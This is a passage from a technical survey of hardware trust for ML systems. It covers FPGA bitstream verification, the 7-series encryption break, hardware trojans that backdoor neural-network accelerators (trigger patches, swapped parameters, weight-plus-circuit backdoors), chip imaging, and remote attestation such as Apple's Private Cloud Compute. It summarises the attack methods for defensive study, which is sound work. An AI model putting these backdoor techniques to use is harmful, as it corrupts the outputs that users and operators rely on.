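Exporting the finished netlist from the vendor's software doesn't solve the problem either, because malicious software can export a clean netlist and write a different circuit into the bitstream.

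### Turning the bitstream back into a netlist

A defender can instead convert the bitstream back into a netlist and compare that with the design. In *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance*, Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders (2021) of Brigham Young University tried this on Lattice's iCE40 family of small FPGAs. The conversion relied on Wolf's open-source project IceStorm, which documents the iCE40's bitstream format. Wolf was also one of the researchers behind the attack.

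A recovered netlist contains no names for its internal wires. Only the names of the chip's input and output pins can be restored, using a file that the designer wrote. When Cahill and colleagues compared recovered netlists with the original Verilog, only 12% matched, although nobody had tampered with any of them. The build software had reorganised the circuits in harmless ways that the commercial checker couldn't handle. In another test, the comparison failed because the software had removed a single flip-flop from a simple counter that blinked a light.

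The researchers then made three changes:

- They ran the open-source synthesis program Yosys first, and compared the bitstream with its netlist instead of the Verilog.
- They chose a setting in Lattice's software that seemed to alter this netlist less.
- They switched to OneSpin 360 EC-FPGA, an equivalence checker designed for FPGAs.

All 17 test designs now matched. They included small processors and an encryption circuit, and the largest had a few thousand lookup tables. Circuits built with the new procedure used about 15% more lookup tables on average.

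To see whether the check would catch an attack, the researchers altered each design 20 times. They flipped one or five bits in a lookup table, swapped two wires, or connected an internal signal to an extra output. Some random changes have no effect, such as those to a table entry that the circuit never uses, so they tested separately whether each change had one. They report that the check detected every change that did.

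Unmodified designs took between 3.2 and 308 seconds to check. For altered designs, the average time ranged from 8 seconds to about five hours, and a few checks were still running after more than a week. A user who knows that unmodified builds of a design pass within minutes can still treat a much longer run as a warning, although it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

### Comparing structure instead of function

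These checks are slow because the checker has to prove that two differently built circuits always behave alike, without a list of which flip-flop in one corresponds to which in the other. Ten unnamed flip-flops can be paired with ten others in more than 3.6 million ways. Checkers can avoid trying every pairing, but the number of possible pairings still grows very quickly with the size of the circuit.

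In *Assuring Netlist-to-Bitstream Equivalence using Physical Netlist Generation and Structural Comparison*, McKendrick, Faulkner and Goeders (2023) avoided this search by rewriting the design's netlist until it should have exactly the same cells and wires as the bitstream, and then checking that it did. They used an Artix-7, a larger FPGA from Xilinx (now part of AMD), and recovered the bitstream's netlist with two open-source tools, Project X-Ray and fasm2bels.

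The rewriting program repeats the changes that placement and routing make. For example, the netlist from synthesis may contain tables with one to six inputs, but the chip has only six-input tables, so the program replaces the smaller ones. It also reorders inputs that the router has swapped, merges two tables if the chip uses one physical table for both, and adds a table wherever the router has sent a signal through one only to reach a flip-flop.

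The program learns about these changes from Vivado, the Xilinx build software that is itself under suspicion. McKendrick and colleagues argue that this is safe because none of the rewriting steps changes what the circuit does. False information from Vivado would lead the program to produce the wrong layout and make the comparison fail, but it would not let a malicious bitstream pass. The argument is convincing if the program carries out each step correctly, which the researchers argue informally but do not prove. Their prototype also uses Vivado to convert one file, a job they say a trusted tool should do in real use.

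The comparison works by elimination. The neuron's ReLU has one table for each bit of the output, and all of these tables have the same contents, so the program can't distinguish them by contents alone. However, only one drives the output pin for the lowest bit, and the pins are already identified. The program can therefore match that table, then its input wires, then the cells at the other ends of those wires, and so on through the circuit. If a cell has no possible partner, the two circuits differ. In the worst case, the program matches only one cell on each pass through the list, so the running time grows with the square of the number of cells.

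The method confirmed 42 designs. The largest, a computer-vision circuit with 13,164 lookup tables, took 237 seconds to compare, even though the researchers wrote the program in Python, a slow language. They also made 100 random changes to the recovered netlist of each design, and the program caught all 4,200. But they made these changes after converting the bitstream, so the test shows only that the comparison works, not that the conversion tools would detect every altered bit in a file.

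Another 13 designs failed, five because of a bug in the program that reads netlists and eight because the conversion tools couldn't handle the bitstream correctly. These failures would block an honest user but wouldn't let an attacker through.

Both Brigham Young methods assume that the netlist from synthesis is correct. Lutsig could help because it produces a netlist with a proof that the netlist matches the Verilog. If Lutsig and the comparison program supported the same cells, a result about the Verilog could extend to the bitstream. The trusted computing base would then include the comparison program and the conversion tools, but not Vivado's placement, routing and bit generation.

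### Commercial tools and US defence guidance

Companies sell tools for checking the whole path from source to bitstream. Siemens' *GOMACTech 2025 Preview* (2025) describes two products used in sequence. Siemens' Questa Equivalent FPGA compares the source with the netlist from synthesis, then compares that netlist with the one after placement and routing. PV-Bit, from the American company Graf Research, compares this final netlist with the bitstream.

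According to Graf Research's *User-driven verification of FPGA bitstreams*, PV-Bit checks the configuration file against the circuit design without reverse engineering, thanks to a patented method and the company's relationships with FPGA vendors. PV-Bit also produces a signed report listing the features it evaluated. Customers should read this list carefully, because an attacker could use any feature missing from it.

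Siemens states that the chain guarantees identical behaviour for all inputs and all time. Neither company's account gives running times or tests with injected changes, so there is much less public evidence than for the university tools. Users must also trust Graf Research and the information vendors have given it. Even so, the chain would be useful against malware that has infected a designer's copy of the build software.

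Equivalence checking doesn't find mistakes in the design itself. Siemens' *FPGA Equivalence Checking* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which 87% of FPGA projects had significant bugs that reached production. That figure is a weak argument for equivalence checkers, because many of the bugs were presumably in the design, and a correct build would reproduce them.

*DoD Microelectronics* (2024), the US National Security Agency's guidance for defence projects on protecting FPGAs against low-cost attacks, recommends equivalence checking "to the greatest extent possible". It describes the check in two ways. In one passage, projects compare the source with the final bitstream. In another, they compare the source with the netlist after placement, and continue to the bitstream where commercial tools allow. The difference matters because the attack by Krieg and colleagues would pass a check that stops at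 the netlist.

Both passages also require the check to cover the chip's configuration settings, such as those for debugging access and key storage. These settings aren't part of the circuit, so comparing only the netlists could miss a change to them. The NSA acknowledges that equivalence checking is technically challenging on FPGAs and offers to help projects with it.

The same document recommends that projects use reproducible builds, generating each bitstream on two computers with separately obtained copies of the same build software. This would expose malware that altered one copy, but not a backdoor the vendor shipped to everyone. The document dates from May 2024 and is still the latest version in NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, a list that includes publications up to August 2026.

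### Bitstreams that come with a proof

In all these methods, the person checking the bitstream does most of the work. Drzevitzky's doctoral thesis at Paderborn University, *Proof-Carrying Hardware*, applies proof-carrying code to FPGAs, so that the producer supplies a proof with the bitstream.

Suppose a customer specifies the neuron's ReLU and a supplier builds it. The supplier connects the specified circuit and the finished one to the same inputs and adds gates that output 1 whenever their results differ. A solver then proves that this combined circuit, called a miter, can never output 1.

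The solver assumes that the miter's output is 1 and derives a contradiction in small steps. For example, it might derive "b" from "a or b" and "not a, or b". The customer checks that each step follows. The customer also rebuilds the miter from the received bitstream and the original specification to confirm that the proof is about the right circuit. If someone has changed the table from 0010 to 0011, the miter outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, so no valid proof exists.

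Drzevitzky demonstrated this for circuits without memory, and for circuits with memory over a limited number of clock cycles. The main examples were guards that control which areas of memory the other circuits on a chip may use. In the tests, the producer did most of the work, as intended. But the thesis used an abstract FPGA with a bitstream format that Drzevitzky had designed, so it didn't have to deal with secret formats. The Paderborn group later used induction to prove properties that hold for any number of clock cycles.

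*Proof-Carrying Hardware Versus the Stealthy Malicious LUT Hardware Trojan* (Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner, 2019) applies the group's method to real chips, using it on iCE40 bitstreams to stop the attack by Krieg and colleagues. The method works because the recipient derives the circuit from the bitstream itself, where the malicious change is already active.

Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner then found a way around their own defence. *Malicious Routing* (2021) describes a circuit that stays dormant in the bitstream and becomes active only when someone programs the chip. The file can therefore pass a check even though the programmed chip is malicious. The comparison program by McKendrick and colleagues might also miss a dormant circuit, because it doesn't examine circuitry unconnected to the design's inputs and outputs. A stricter program could reject every bitstream that contains anything the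 design doesn't account for, but its developers would need to know what every bit does.

### Limits for neural network accelerators

Public knowledge of bitstream formats is still incomplete. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2024), Klix, Albartus and colleagues recovered the netlist of an iPhone 7's iCE40 chip, the part that controls the vibration imitating a button press. They had extended IceStorm's database, but 36 wires in the recovered netlist still lacked a beginning or an end. The researchers repaired these by hand after studying the surrounding circuit. A defender who repaired wires this way would be guessing in the places where the file and the design might differ.

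Published claims can be misleading for larger chips. Karadağ and colleagues list several papers that report recovering a format with 100% accuracy after very small tests, including one test on a 3-bit adder. They consider IceStorm and Project X-Ray the only usable public tools for recovering netlists, and neither is complete.

The tools that McKendrick and colleagues used don't support the Artix-7's ready-made multiplier blocks and only partly support its larger memory blocks. These are among the parts that neural networks need most, because an accelerator normally uses the multipliers for its arithmetic and the memory for its weights. The quantized neuron could work without either, because a synthesis tool can build it from shifts, additions and subtractions. A larger network built this way would need far more lookup tables and would probably run more slowly.

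Size is a less serious problem. Jin and colleagues describe Amazon's cloud FPGAs as having more than two million logic cells. That is roughly 150 times the number of lookup tables in the largest design that McKendrick and colleagues checked, although logic cells and lookup tables aren't quite the same. If the comparison time grew in proportion to size, the 237 seconds for that design would become about 10 hours, or about nine weeks if it grew with the square of the size. Between the two largest designs tested, the number of lookup tables increased 4.7 times and the comparison time 5.5 times, which is closer to proportional growth. Writing the program in a faster language could also reduce the time considerably.

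Encrypted components are harder to check because the customer has no readable netlist to compare with the bitstream. Many designs include ready-made circuits from the FPGA maker or another company, and some suppliers encrypt these circuits to protect their designs. The NSA tells projects to accept only unobfuscated third-party designs. Graf Research instead hides the details of encrypted components from the user during the comparison, so the user has to trust the result.

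Cloud customers have even less control. Jin and colleagues explain that the provider combines the customer's circuit with its own circuit for communicating with the server, then builds the bitstream. To check the whole file, the customer would need both the bitstream and a netlist of the provider's circuit.

### What open-source tools change

Open-source tools made the work at Brigham Young possible. Cahill and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it would not have been feasible five years earlier. Users can also replace the vendor's synthesis program with Yosys, whose source they can read. On some chips, they can replace the later steps as well, and then check the tools that generate the bitstream with the methods used to check compilers, such as reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling.

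Building a design with both open and proprietary tools doesn't normally produce identical bitstreams, because the tools place the cells differently. Users would have to convert both bitstreams to netlists and compare those. Ideally, the conversion wouldn't depend on the format database that the open tools use to write bitstreams, because a mistake in a shared database can go undetected. For example, if the database lists one setting under another's name, the build tool writes the wrong bits and the conversion tool reads them back as the intended setting.

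The databases also depend on the vendors' software. IceStorm's developers worked out the iCE40 format by giving Lattice's software many designs and studying the files it produced. A chip feature that none of these files use won't appear in the database. Open tools can therefore help users detect a malicious build program, but they offer little protection against a chip maker that has hidden a feature in the chip.

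Attackers can also use knowledge of the format to copy designs or alter bitstreams. Klix and colleagues agreed with Apple and Lattice not to publish their conversion tool for this family of chips. This limits misuse, but it also keeps defenders from using the tool to check their own files.

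## Broken bitstream encryption and hidden circuits in accelerators

A bitstream that matches its design still has to reach the chip unchanged, and the chip must not contain a hidden circuit that interferes with it. Researchers have shown both kinds of failure on Xilinx products. Either can happen even when the model, the software and the build records are all correct.

### The 7-series break

Most FPGAs lose their circuit when the power goes off, so they load the bitstream from a separate memory chip at every start. Anyone who can open the device can often read that memory or tap the connection. FPGA makers therefore introduced bitstream encryption around the turn of the millennium. Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020), in *The Unpatchable Silicon*, examined the version in Xilinx's 7-series, which includes the Artix-7 from the previous section. It was meant to guarantee two things:

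- Confidentiality: the owner encrypts the bitstream with AES-256, a standard cipher, and stores the key inside the FPGA. Someone who copies the file can't read the design.
- Authenticity: the file includes a tag, a short value calculated from its contents and a second secret key. The FPGA recalculates the tag and rejects the file if the two differ, so nobody without the keys should be able to change the circuit.

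Ender and colleagues broke both guarantees. They could decrypt a complete bitstream, which took 3 hours and 42 minutes for one Kintex-7 chip, and create new bitstreams that the FPGA accepted as genuine. Earlier attacks on this series had required physical access and usually costly equipment, such as lasers. This one required only access to the interface that the FPGA receives its bitstream through. In some products a networked microcontroller controls that interface, so an attacker might be able to carry out the attack remotely.

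The encryption failed because the FPGA acted on parts of the decrypted file before checking the authentication tag, not because of a flaw in the cipher. The key for the tag was inside the encrypted file, so anyone who broke the encryption could also forge tags. A digital signature would have prevented the forgery, because the file would not have contained the key needed to sign.

A proof that the chip matched its specification would not have caught the flaw, because the flaw was already visible in Xilinx's documentation. Catching it would have meant checking a separate requirement, such as that decrypted data never reaches a register outsiders can read.

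The researchers reported the flaw to Xilinx on 24 September 2019. The company confirmed the next day that the flaw existed and could not be patched without changing the silicon. The decryption circuit is a fixed part of the chip, unlike the logic that the bitstream configures. The 7-series brought in about 35% of Xilinx's revenue in 2018, and FPGAs can stay in use for decades.

The break doesn't affect the build records for the neuron's bitstream F, but an attacker who reaches the configuration interface can make the FPGA run a different bitstream.

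In *Patching FPGAs*, Puschner, Becker and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker had already got past the encryption, and modified the bitstream of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, on a 7-series FPGA. They added circuits in unused parts of the FPGA without changing the original wiring or its timing. One circuit captured a secret encryption key, and another replaced instructions on their way to the processor so that the chip sent out the key with its normal output.

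They used Project X-Ray, the same incomplete format database that McKendrick and colleagues used to check bitstreams. Its gaps matter less to an attacker than to a defender, because the attacker has to understand only the bits that the added circuit needs.

Newer Xilinx families, UltraScale and UltraScale+, resisted the attack. They use a different encryption scheme, and Ender and colleagues suspect that it checks each small block of data before the FPGA acts on it, though they knew of no official explanation. These families can also check public-key signatures. However, the security company F-Secure found that chips combining UltraScale+ logic with a processor left part of the start-up file unchecked in a mode that used encryption without signatures.

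### Thirty changed parameters

A supplier, or someone who has infiltrated one, can also put a malicious circuit into the accelerator itself. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this on an UltraScale+ FPGA with Xilinx's Vitis AI accelerator, a commercial circuit design for running neural networks. The altered accelerator ran a network that recognises German traffic signs. When a stop sign carried a patch covering 6.25% of the image, the network usually classified it as a right-of-way sign.

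An accelerator's designer normally doesn't know which networks it will run, so the attack has to happen in stages. First, someone adds a dormant circuit to the accelerator. Once the product is in use, an attacker obtains the network from a device, works out which parameters to change, and loads the new values into the circuit, perhaps during a car's inspection. From then on, the circuit detects that network and replaces those parameters as they pass from main memory into the accelerator.

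The hidden circuit has little room for storage, so the attacker wants to change few parameters, but the smallest number isn't always best. One method needed only two changes, but they were so large that quantization altered nearly every other parameter in the network's last layer. For example, the neuron's weights, 0.5 and −0.25, are stored in units of 0.5/127. If an attacker replaced −0.25 with 5, the unit would grow to 5/127 and 0.5 would be stored as 13 instead of 127, so the attacker would have to replace that weight too.

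Warnecke and colleagues therefore used a method that penalises the total size of the changes. On the accelerator, changing 30 parameters made the trigger work 78.15% of the time, and changing more raised this to at most about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean quantized network. The accelerator's circuit grew by 0.24% and ran at the same speed. The 30 parameters are less than 0.0003% of the network's more than ten million. The paper gives the share as 0.069%, which matches their share of the roughly 44,000 parameters in the last layer.

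### Why the earlier checks miss it

Suppose the accelerator runs the quantized neuron and the hidden circuit replaces −64 with +64. When an attacker made this change in a file, the customer's check of the build records exposed it. The hidden circuit leaves the files unchanged, so all five checks succeed even though the neuron gives 0.852 instead of 0.348. An attestation report containing the model's hash would also be accurate.

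The robustness proof also remains correct, but it applies to a neuron with weights 127 and −64, while the arithmetic unit receives 127 and 64. Kernel checks such as Volta's have the same limitation because they depend on memory reads returning the stored values.

Comparing the bitstream with the design won't reveal the hidden circuit if the supplier put it in the design. Buyers can't easily inspect the design either, because Xilinx distributes the accelerator's source encrypted. Warnecke and colleagues did not build a version of the attack for fixed chips such as Google's TPUs, but they argue that it would also work on them if the circuit had some way to receive the new parameters.

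A later attack, *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), splits the backdoor between the network's weights and the chip. It slightly alters the weights so that up to three neurons respond unusually strongly to a trigger. A hidden circuit, which adds at most 0.1% to the chip's area, detects that response and changes the output scores. The altered networks gave the attacker's answer for 93% to 100% of triggered inputs with the circuit, and for at most 0.6% without it. The backdoor scanners Neural Cleanse and MNTD detected none of the altered networks. Someone who had trained the original network could detect the change by comparing hashes of the weights, but only if the finished device allowed them to read the weights.

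*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) considers a supplier that both trains the network and makes the chip, which would leave the customer with no clean original for comparison. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) inserted a trojan through a compromised FPGA tool and cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.19% to 10.00%.

### Authenticated loading

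When an FPGA checks a tag or signature before loading a bitstream, the trusted reference is the key and the checking circuit. Detection rates aren't a useful measure here because an altered file practically never passes if the cryptography and the circuit are sound, yet the forged files passed on the 7-series.

In their attack, Warnecke and colleagues loaded the replacement parameters through a modified bitstream, a step that sound authentication would have blocked. Authentication would not have stopped a supplier who signed a design that already contained the trojan, or an attacker who used a separate interface built into a fixed chip.

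### Chip imaging

Technicians can compare images of a manufactured chip with its layout, the drawing from which the factory makes it, so the layout has to be trustworthy. They usually grind or etch the chip, which destroys it, and photograph it with an electron microscope. The equipment can cost millions of dollars, according to Karadağ and colleagues.

In 2023 Puschner and others published images of four chips in which some cells (small ready-made circuits such as logic gates) differed from the layouts. Their software missed some of the differences, all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. It was unclear whether sharper images would have revealed them. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues investigated this in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) by comparing the positions of vias, vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots. If two cells have 16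 dots between them and 12 line up, their similarity is 12/16, or 0.75. Averaging over many copies of each cell removed most of the noise.

| Process | Average similarity of different cells | Pairs with identical dots |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0.373 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 0.5 | 5 |

The new method found every replaced cell in the 2023 chips, although it raised more false alarms at 65 nm. But detection depends on which cells the attacker replaces. When Dorschel and colleagues tested the most similar pairs of cells, the method missed nearly all swaps between cells with identical dots. At 65 nm, it also missed about half the swaps in two of the ten most similar pairs.

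Many of the cell pairs that are hardest to tell apart are useful to an attacker because they are logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which flips it. In the layout of a small 28 nm processor, swapping two cells gave every program full privileges. The researchers showed this in simulation, not on a manufactured chip. Sharper images alone would not expose such a swap, though more expensive techniques that show the chemical treatment of the silicon might.

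Designers can avoid the problem by not using the cell types involved. At 28 nm, excluding all nine increased the processor's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

Imaging destroys the chip, so it provides evidence only about the others in the batch. If someone altered the masks, the stencils that the factory uses for every chip, imaging one chip could be enough to detect the change. If someone instead replaced one finished chip in a hundred, imaging ten would find a bad one only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096).

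Comparing images of a chip with its layout also wouldn't reveal a trojan like the one by Warnecke and colleagues if the designer were malicious, because the layout would contain the trojan too. The buyer would have to recover the whole circuit and work out what each part was for. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results for only 7 of the 30 sets of software and data that researchers had published on this kind of analysis.

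### Side-channel measurements

A circuit's power consumption and electromagnetic radiation depend on what it is doing, so an active trojan may change them. The usual method compares a suspect chip with one known to be clean, but buyers rarely have a clean chip. External measurements are cheaper than imaging, but *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that they are worse at locating a trojan and may require more samples.

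Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, tried to detect trojans without a clean chip for comparison. They measured the radiation from an encryption circuit on an FPGA while it processed 1,000 inputs, reduced each measurement to one number, and looked for two separate groups. With one trojan, the groups were clearly separated, with centres near 0.06 and 0.8, but that trojan was active for about half of the inputs. Tahghigh and Salmani expect triggered trojans to appear in just 2–5% of measurements, and their method would miss trojans that rare because it flags a chip only if roughly 20% of the measurements look abnormal.

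These tests measure how well the groups separate, not what share of infected chips the method would catch. The method would probably miss the trojan in the traffic-sign accelerator. That circuit replaces the parameters every time the network runs, with or without a trigger, so there might be no second group to find. Amgain and colleagues argue that their trojan's effect would disappear among normal manufacturing differences, but they didn't test this.

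### Monitors on the chip

A monitor built into the chip can check data as the chip uses it. The simplest version adds a parity bit to each number, which records whether the number has an odd or even count of ones in binary. In eight-bit binary, −64 is 11000000, with two ones, and 64 is 01000000, with one. If a trojan changed −64 to 64 but left the parity bit alone, the monitor would raise an alarm. It would miss a change from −64 to 96, because 96 is 01100000, which also has two ones.

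*Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) tests stronger codes on 10,000 random trojan activations. By design, the checkers can raise false alarms only if a hardware fault changes the data. A version that checked 16 bits at a time missed more activations than versions that checked 8 or 32, so the miss rate didn't consistently rise or fall with the number of bits checked.

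The check bits are the trusted reference here, and they have to come from before the point where the trojan acts. In the traffic-sign accelerator, they would have to be calculated outside the accelerator. *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024) instead uses small coils on the chip to measure its electromagnetic radiation, and doesn't need a clean chip for comparison. With either approach, the factory that might insert the trojan also builds the monitor.

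### Running the same input on different hardware

Another option is to run the network twice, on hardware from two makers, and compare the answers. The second machine is the reference and, like the second compiler in diverse double-compiling, it only has to avoid making the same mistake as the first. But different brands aren't always independent. Nvidia and AMD, for example, both have GPUs made by TSMC.

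Nobody seems to have published detection rates for comparisons between makers. Warnecke and colleagues discuss comparing the accelerator's outputs with those of the same quantized network run in ordinary software. They point out that this could reveal wrong predictions but would not identify the trigger, and that it would take many comparisons. If an owner rechecked a random 1% of inputs, 20 successful attacks would all escape notice about 82% of the time (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). Rechecking every input would catch each attack but remove most of the benefit of the accelerator.

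Comparing exact scores instead of predictions should work much better against this trojan. Its parameter changes also affect the scores for ordinary inputs, even when the predicted class stays the same. If it changed the neuron's weight from 127 to 126, the output at (1, 1) would be 8740 instead of 8840. Since integer arithmetic is exact, even a small difference would be suspicious. The software would have to match the accelerator's rounding exactly, which is probably easier than getting identical scores from another maker's chip. Comparing scores wouldn't expose the circuit by Amgain and colleagues without a triggered input, because that circuit changes the scores only when it detects the trigger.

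### Repairing a root of trust

A root of trust is a component that other security checks depend on and that nothing else checks. The 7-series decryption circuit had this role, so its flaw also affected designs that had no flaws of their own. For example, OpenTitan's public source code doesn't help if the FPGA accepts an altered version of the design. Puschner and colleagues recommend using FPGAs as roots of trust only when the owner can reliably rule out changes to the bitstream.

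Owners of 7-series devices can make attacks harder, but they can fix the flaw only by replacing the FPGA. Ender and colleagues suggest making the design harder to understand, or adding a circuit to the board that erases the FPGA's key when it detects an attack. The second option works only if the key is in battery-backed memory, and owners must then trust the board as well.

Future products can make less of the root permanent. Researchers have built one such system on Xilinx's Zynq-7000. The FPGA first loads a small signed bitstream containing a decryption circuit, and that circuit then loads the main design. If the decryption circuit turns out to have a flaw, the owner can replace it like any other bitstream. The circuit that checks the first signature is still permanent, so a flaw in it would require new hardware.

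A trojan in an FPGA accelerator is easier to remove than one in a fixed chip, provided the owner can get a clean design to load. In a fixed chip, the trojan stays until the owner replaces the chip. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that the owner could keep using such a chip by changing the order in which the software sends the parameters. Their trojan identifies the parameters to replace by their position in memory, so reordering them would stop it from finding its targets, but it would remain in the chip.

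## Showing what a remote machine is running

Most people who use a large model send their requests to somebody else's computer, so they can't rebuild its software, compare its bitstream with a design or photograph its chips. The operator can send them a signed report of what the machine has loaded, which is called attestation. Or the operator can give evidence that a particular answer is correct, whatever machine produced it.

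### Measuring software as it starts

A machine that supports attestation hashes each piece of software before running it. It combines the hashes in a register, a small store on the chip that software can add to but can't set to a value of its choice. If H is the hash function and B is the quantized neuron's binary, the register R goes through these values:

R₁ = H(0, H(firmware))

R₂ = H(R₁, H(operating system))

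R₃ = H(R₂, H(B))

If an attacker replaces the operating system, the firmware hashes the replacement before starting it, so R₂ is already wrong when the malicious system takes control. That system can add more hashes, but finding one that brings the register back to the expected value is infeasible. Nothing measures the code that runs first, so chip makers usually build it into the chip.

The chip signs the final values with a key held in its hardware. According to documentation from Prem, an AI company, a report from an AMD processor can also contain a nonce (a random number the user has just chosen) and a public key belonging to the protected software. The nonce stops the operator from sending an old report. The public key protects against an operator who gets a genuine report from a clean machine and then sends the user's data to a different one. If the user encrypts the data with that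 key, only the clean machine can read it.

Cloud servers usually run several virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer. Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory and isolate the machine from the operator's software. The result is called a confidential virtual machine. Phala, which offers such machines, lists what the TDX registers hold on Google's cloud: hashes of the firmware, the operating system, its settings and start-up scripts, and a description of the application. If that description includes H(B), a customer can compare it with the last build record for the neuron and so connect the chain of records to a running machine.

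### A request to Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests that need larger models than a phone can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a process with roughly these steps:

1. Apple enters the measurements of every software release in a public log. As with Sigstore's log, nobody can remove an entry without detection.
2. Before a server goes into use, Apple photographs its components, seals it and checks it again at the data centre. Apple then issues a certificate for keys held in the server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips. An outside observer monitors the process.
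3. When the server starts, the Secure Enclave loads a list of permitted programs that Apple has signed. Nobody can extend the list while the server is running, and the server can't compile new code.
4. The server produces a signed report of its software's measurements, which also identifies the public key for encrypting requests to it.
5. The user's phone receives a short list of servers. It checks their certificates and looks for their measurements in the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it.

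If someone changes a server's software, the server's measurement no longer matches any entry in the log, and phones won't encrypt requests for that server. The machines that distribute requests among the servers can't override this, because they don't have the keys to read the requests.

Apple could still enter a malicious release in the log, where others could find it later. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner, so a malicious release might handle requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it.

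### What outsiders can examine

Apple publishes the binaries of every production release, including the operating system and the start-up code. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac check the log's consistency, download a release and run it in a virtual machine. Researchers can also modify the software and study how it behaves. Apple offers up to $1,000,000 for the most serious flaws.

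Source code is available only for selected components, under a licence that limits its use. These include the program that creates and checks attestation reports and the one that enforces the log check on the phone. *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, complains that PCC has no reproducible build, so outsiders can't confirm that the servers run the published source. The criticism is fair, but it matters less than it might seem because researchers can compare the published binaries with the log and analyse them directly. However, they have to look for backdoors in machine code, which is slow, as the ImpNet example showed.

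The models are harder to examine than the software. Apple protects model files against alteration the same way it protects code. But it says it publishes the operating system, applications and other executable files, without mentioning the production weights, and the research tools run demonstration models. An outsider therefore can't run a tool like the Batch Isolation Checker on the graph used for real requests.

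Accurate attestation also doesn't prevent ordinary bugs. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records a flaw in PCC's server software that could have let an attacker with a privileged network position obtain sensitive information. Apple fixed it in a later release, but servers running the earlier one would have passed every check on the phone because they were running exactly the software Apple had logged.

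A more basic objection is that Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, signs the software and writes the program on the phone that checks all of this. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an assessment by a security company, concluded that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. PCC therefore protects well against a dishonest administrator or an intruder in a data centre, but much less well against Apple as a whole. The public log and the outside observer would still make cheating riskier for Apple.

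### Private Cloud Compute on other companies' hardware

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple still controls the software and that phones accept only releases Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a public-style, append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. This partly answers the objection by Trail of Bits, since Apple no longer makes every chip used to attest the software.

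A confidential virtual machine is normally isolated from the operator's software underneath it, so its user can ignore that software. Apple chose not to rely on this isolation alone, and also measures and publishes the underlying software. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, report that Google and Apple built an open-source version of that layer so outsiders could inspect it. In a talk covered by Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, described four levels of security for cloud AI, of which only the highest includes defences against compromised hardware suppliers. When Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centres, it said the service would reach its full set of protections gradually over the summer.

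Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute. In September 2026 the company published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, according to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). Users' devices will be able to check the software before sending personal data.

### What a GPU's report covers

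Checking only the main processor gives a phone no information about the GPU, which does most of a large model's arithmetic. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs therefore produce their own attestation reports. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's post on Nvidia's forum, describes the procedure. The user's software sends a nonce, and the GPU returns signed measurements. The software checks the GPU's certificate and the signature, then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

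NVIDIA lists what these measurements cover: the hardware configuration, the firmware, the GPU's state during start-up and operation, the driver's microcode (low-level code that the driver loads onto the GPU), and some signed proprietary data. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes fields that include the driver and firmware versions and whether the measurements match the reference values. NVIDIA's list of measurements does not include the model's weights or kernels. A successful check shows that a genuine GPU is running NVIDIA-approved firmware, but not which model it is running.

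Outsiders also have trouble interpreting the individual measurements, because the reference files give them generic names such as "Measurement_1". A match with Nvidia's reference values, which Intel calls "golden measurements", doesn't rule out a bug or a backdoor in Nvidia's release.

The weights and kernels reach the GPU from a program on the main processor, so a customer has to look for them in that processor's report:

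| | Main processor's report | GPU's report |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The virtual machine's | The GPU's |
| Operating system | Yes | No |
| GPU driver | If it is part of the measured software | Version and microcode |
| Kernels | If they are part of the measured software | No |
| Weights | Only if the measured software includes their hash | No |

To link the two reports, the program on the main processor also has to check the GPU's report before sending the GPU any data. Otherwise, an operator could show the customer a report from one GPU and use another. The measurement leaves out any kernels that the program downloads after start-up, unless the program checks their hashes against a list that the measurement covers.

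### Committing to the weights

The company Tinfoil serves open-weight models from confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs, and its attestation covers the weights. It packs a model's files into a read-only disk image and puts a hash for the whole image in the configuration that the processor measures. Tinfoil uses a hash tree so that the server can check each part of the image as it reads it, because reading the entire image before starting would be slow for a large model.

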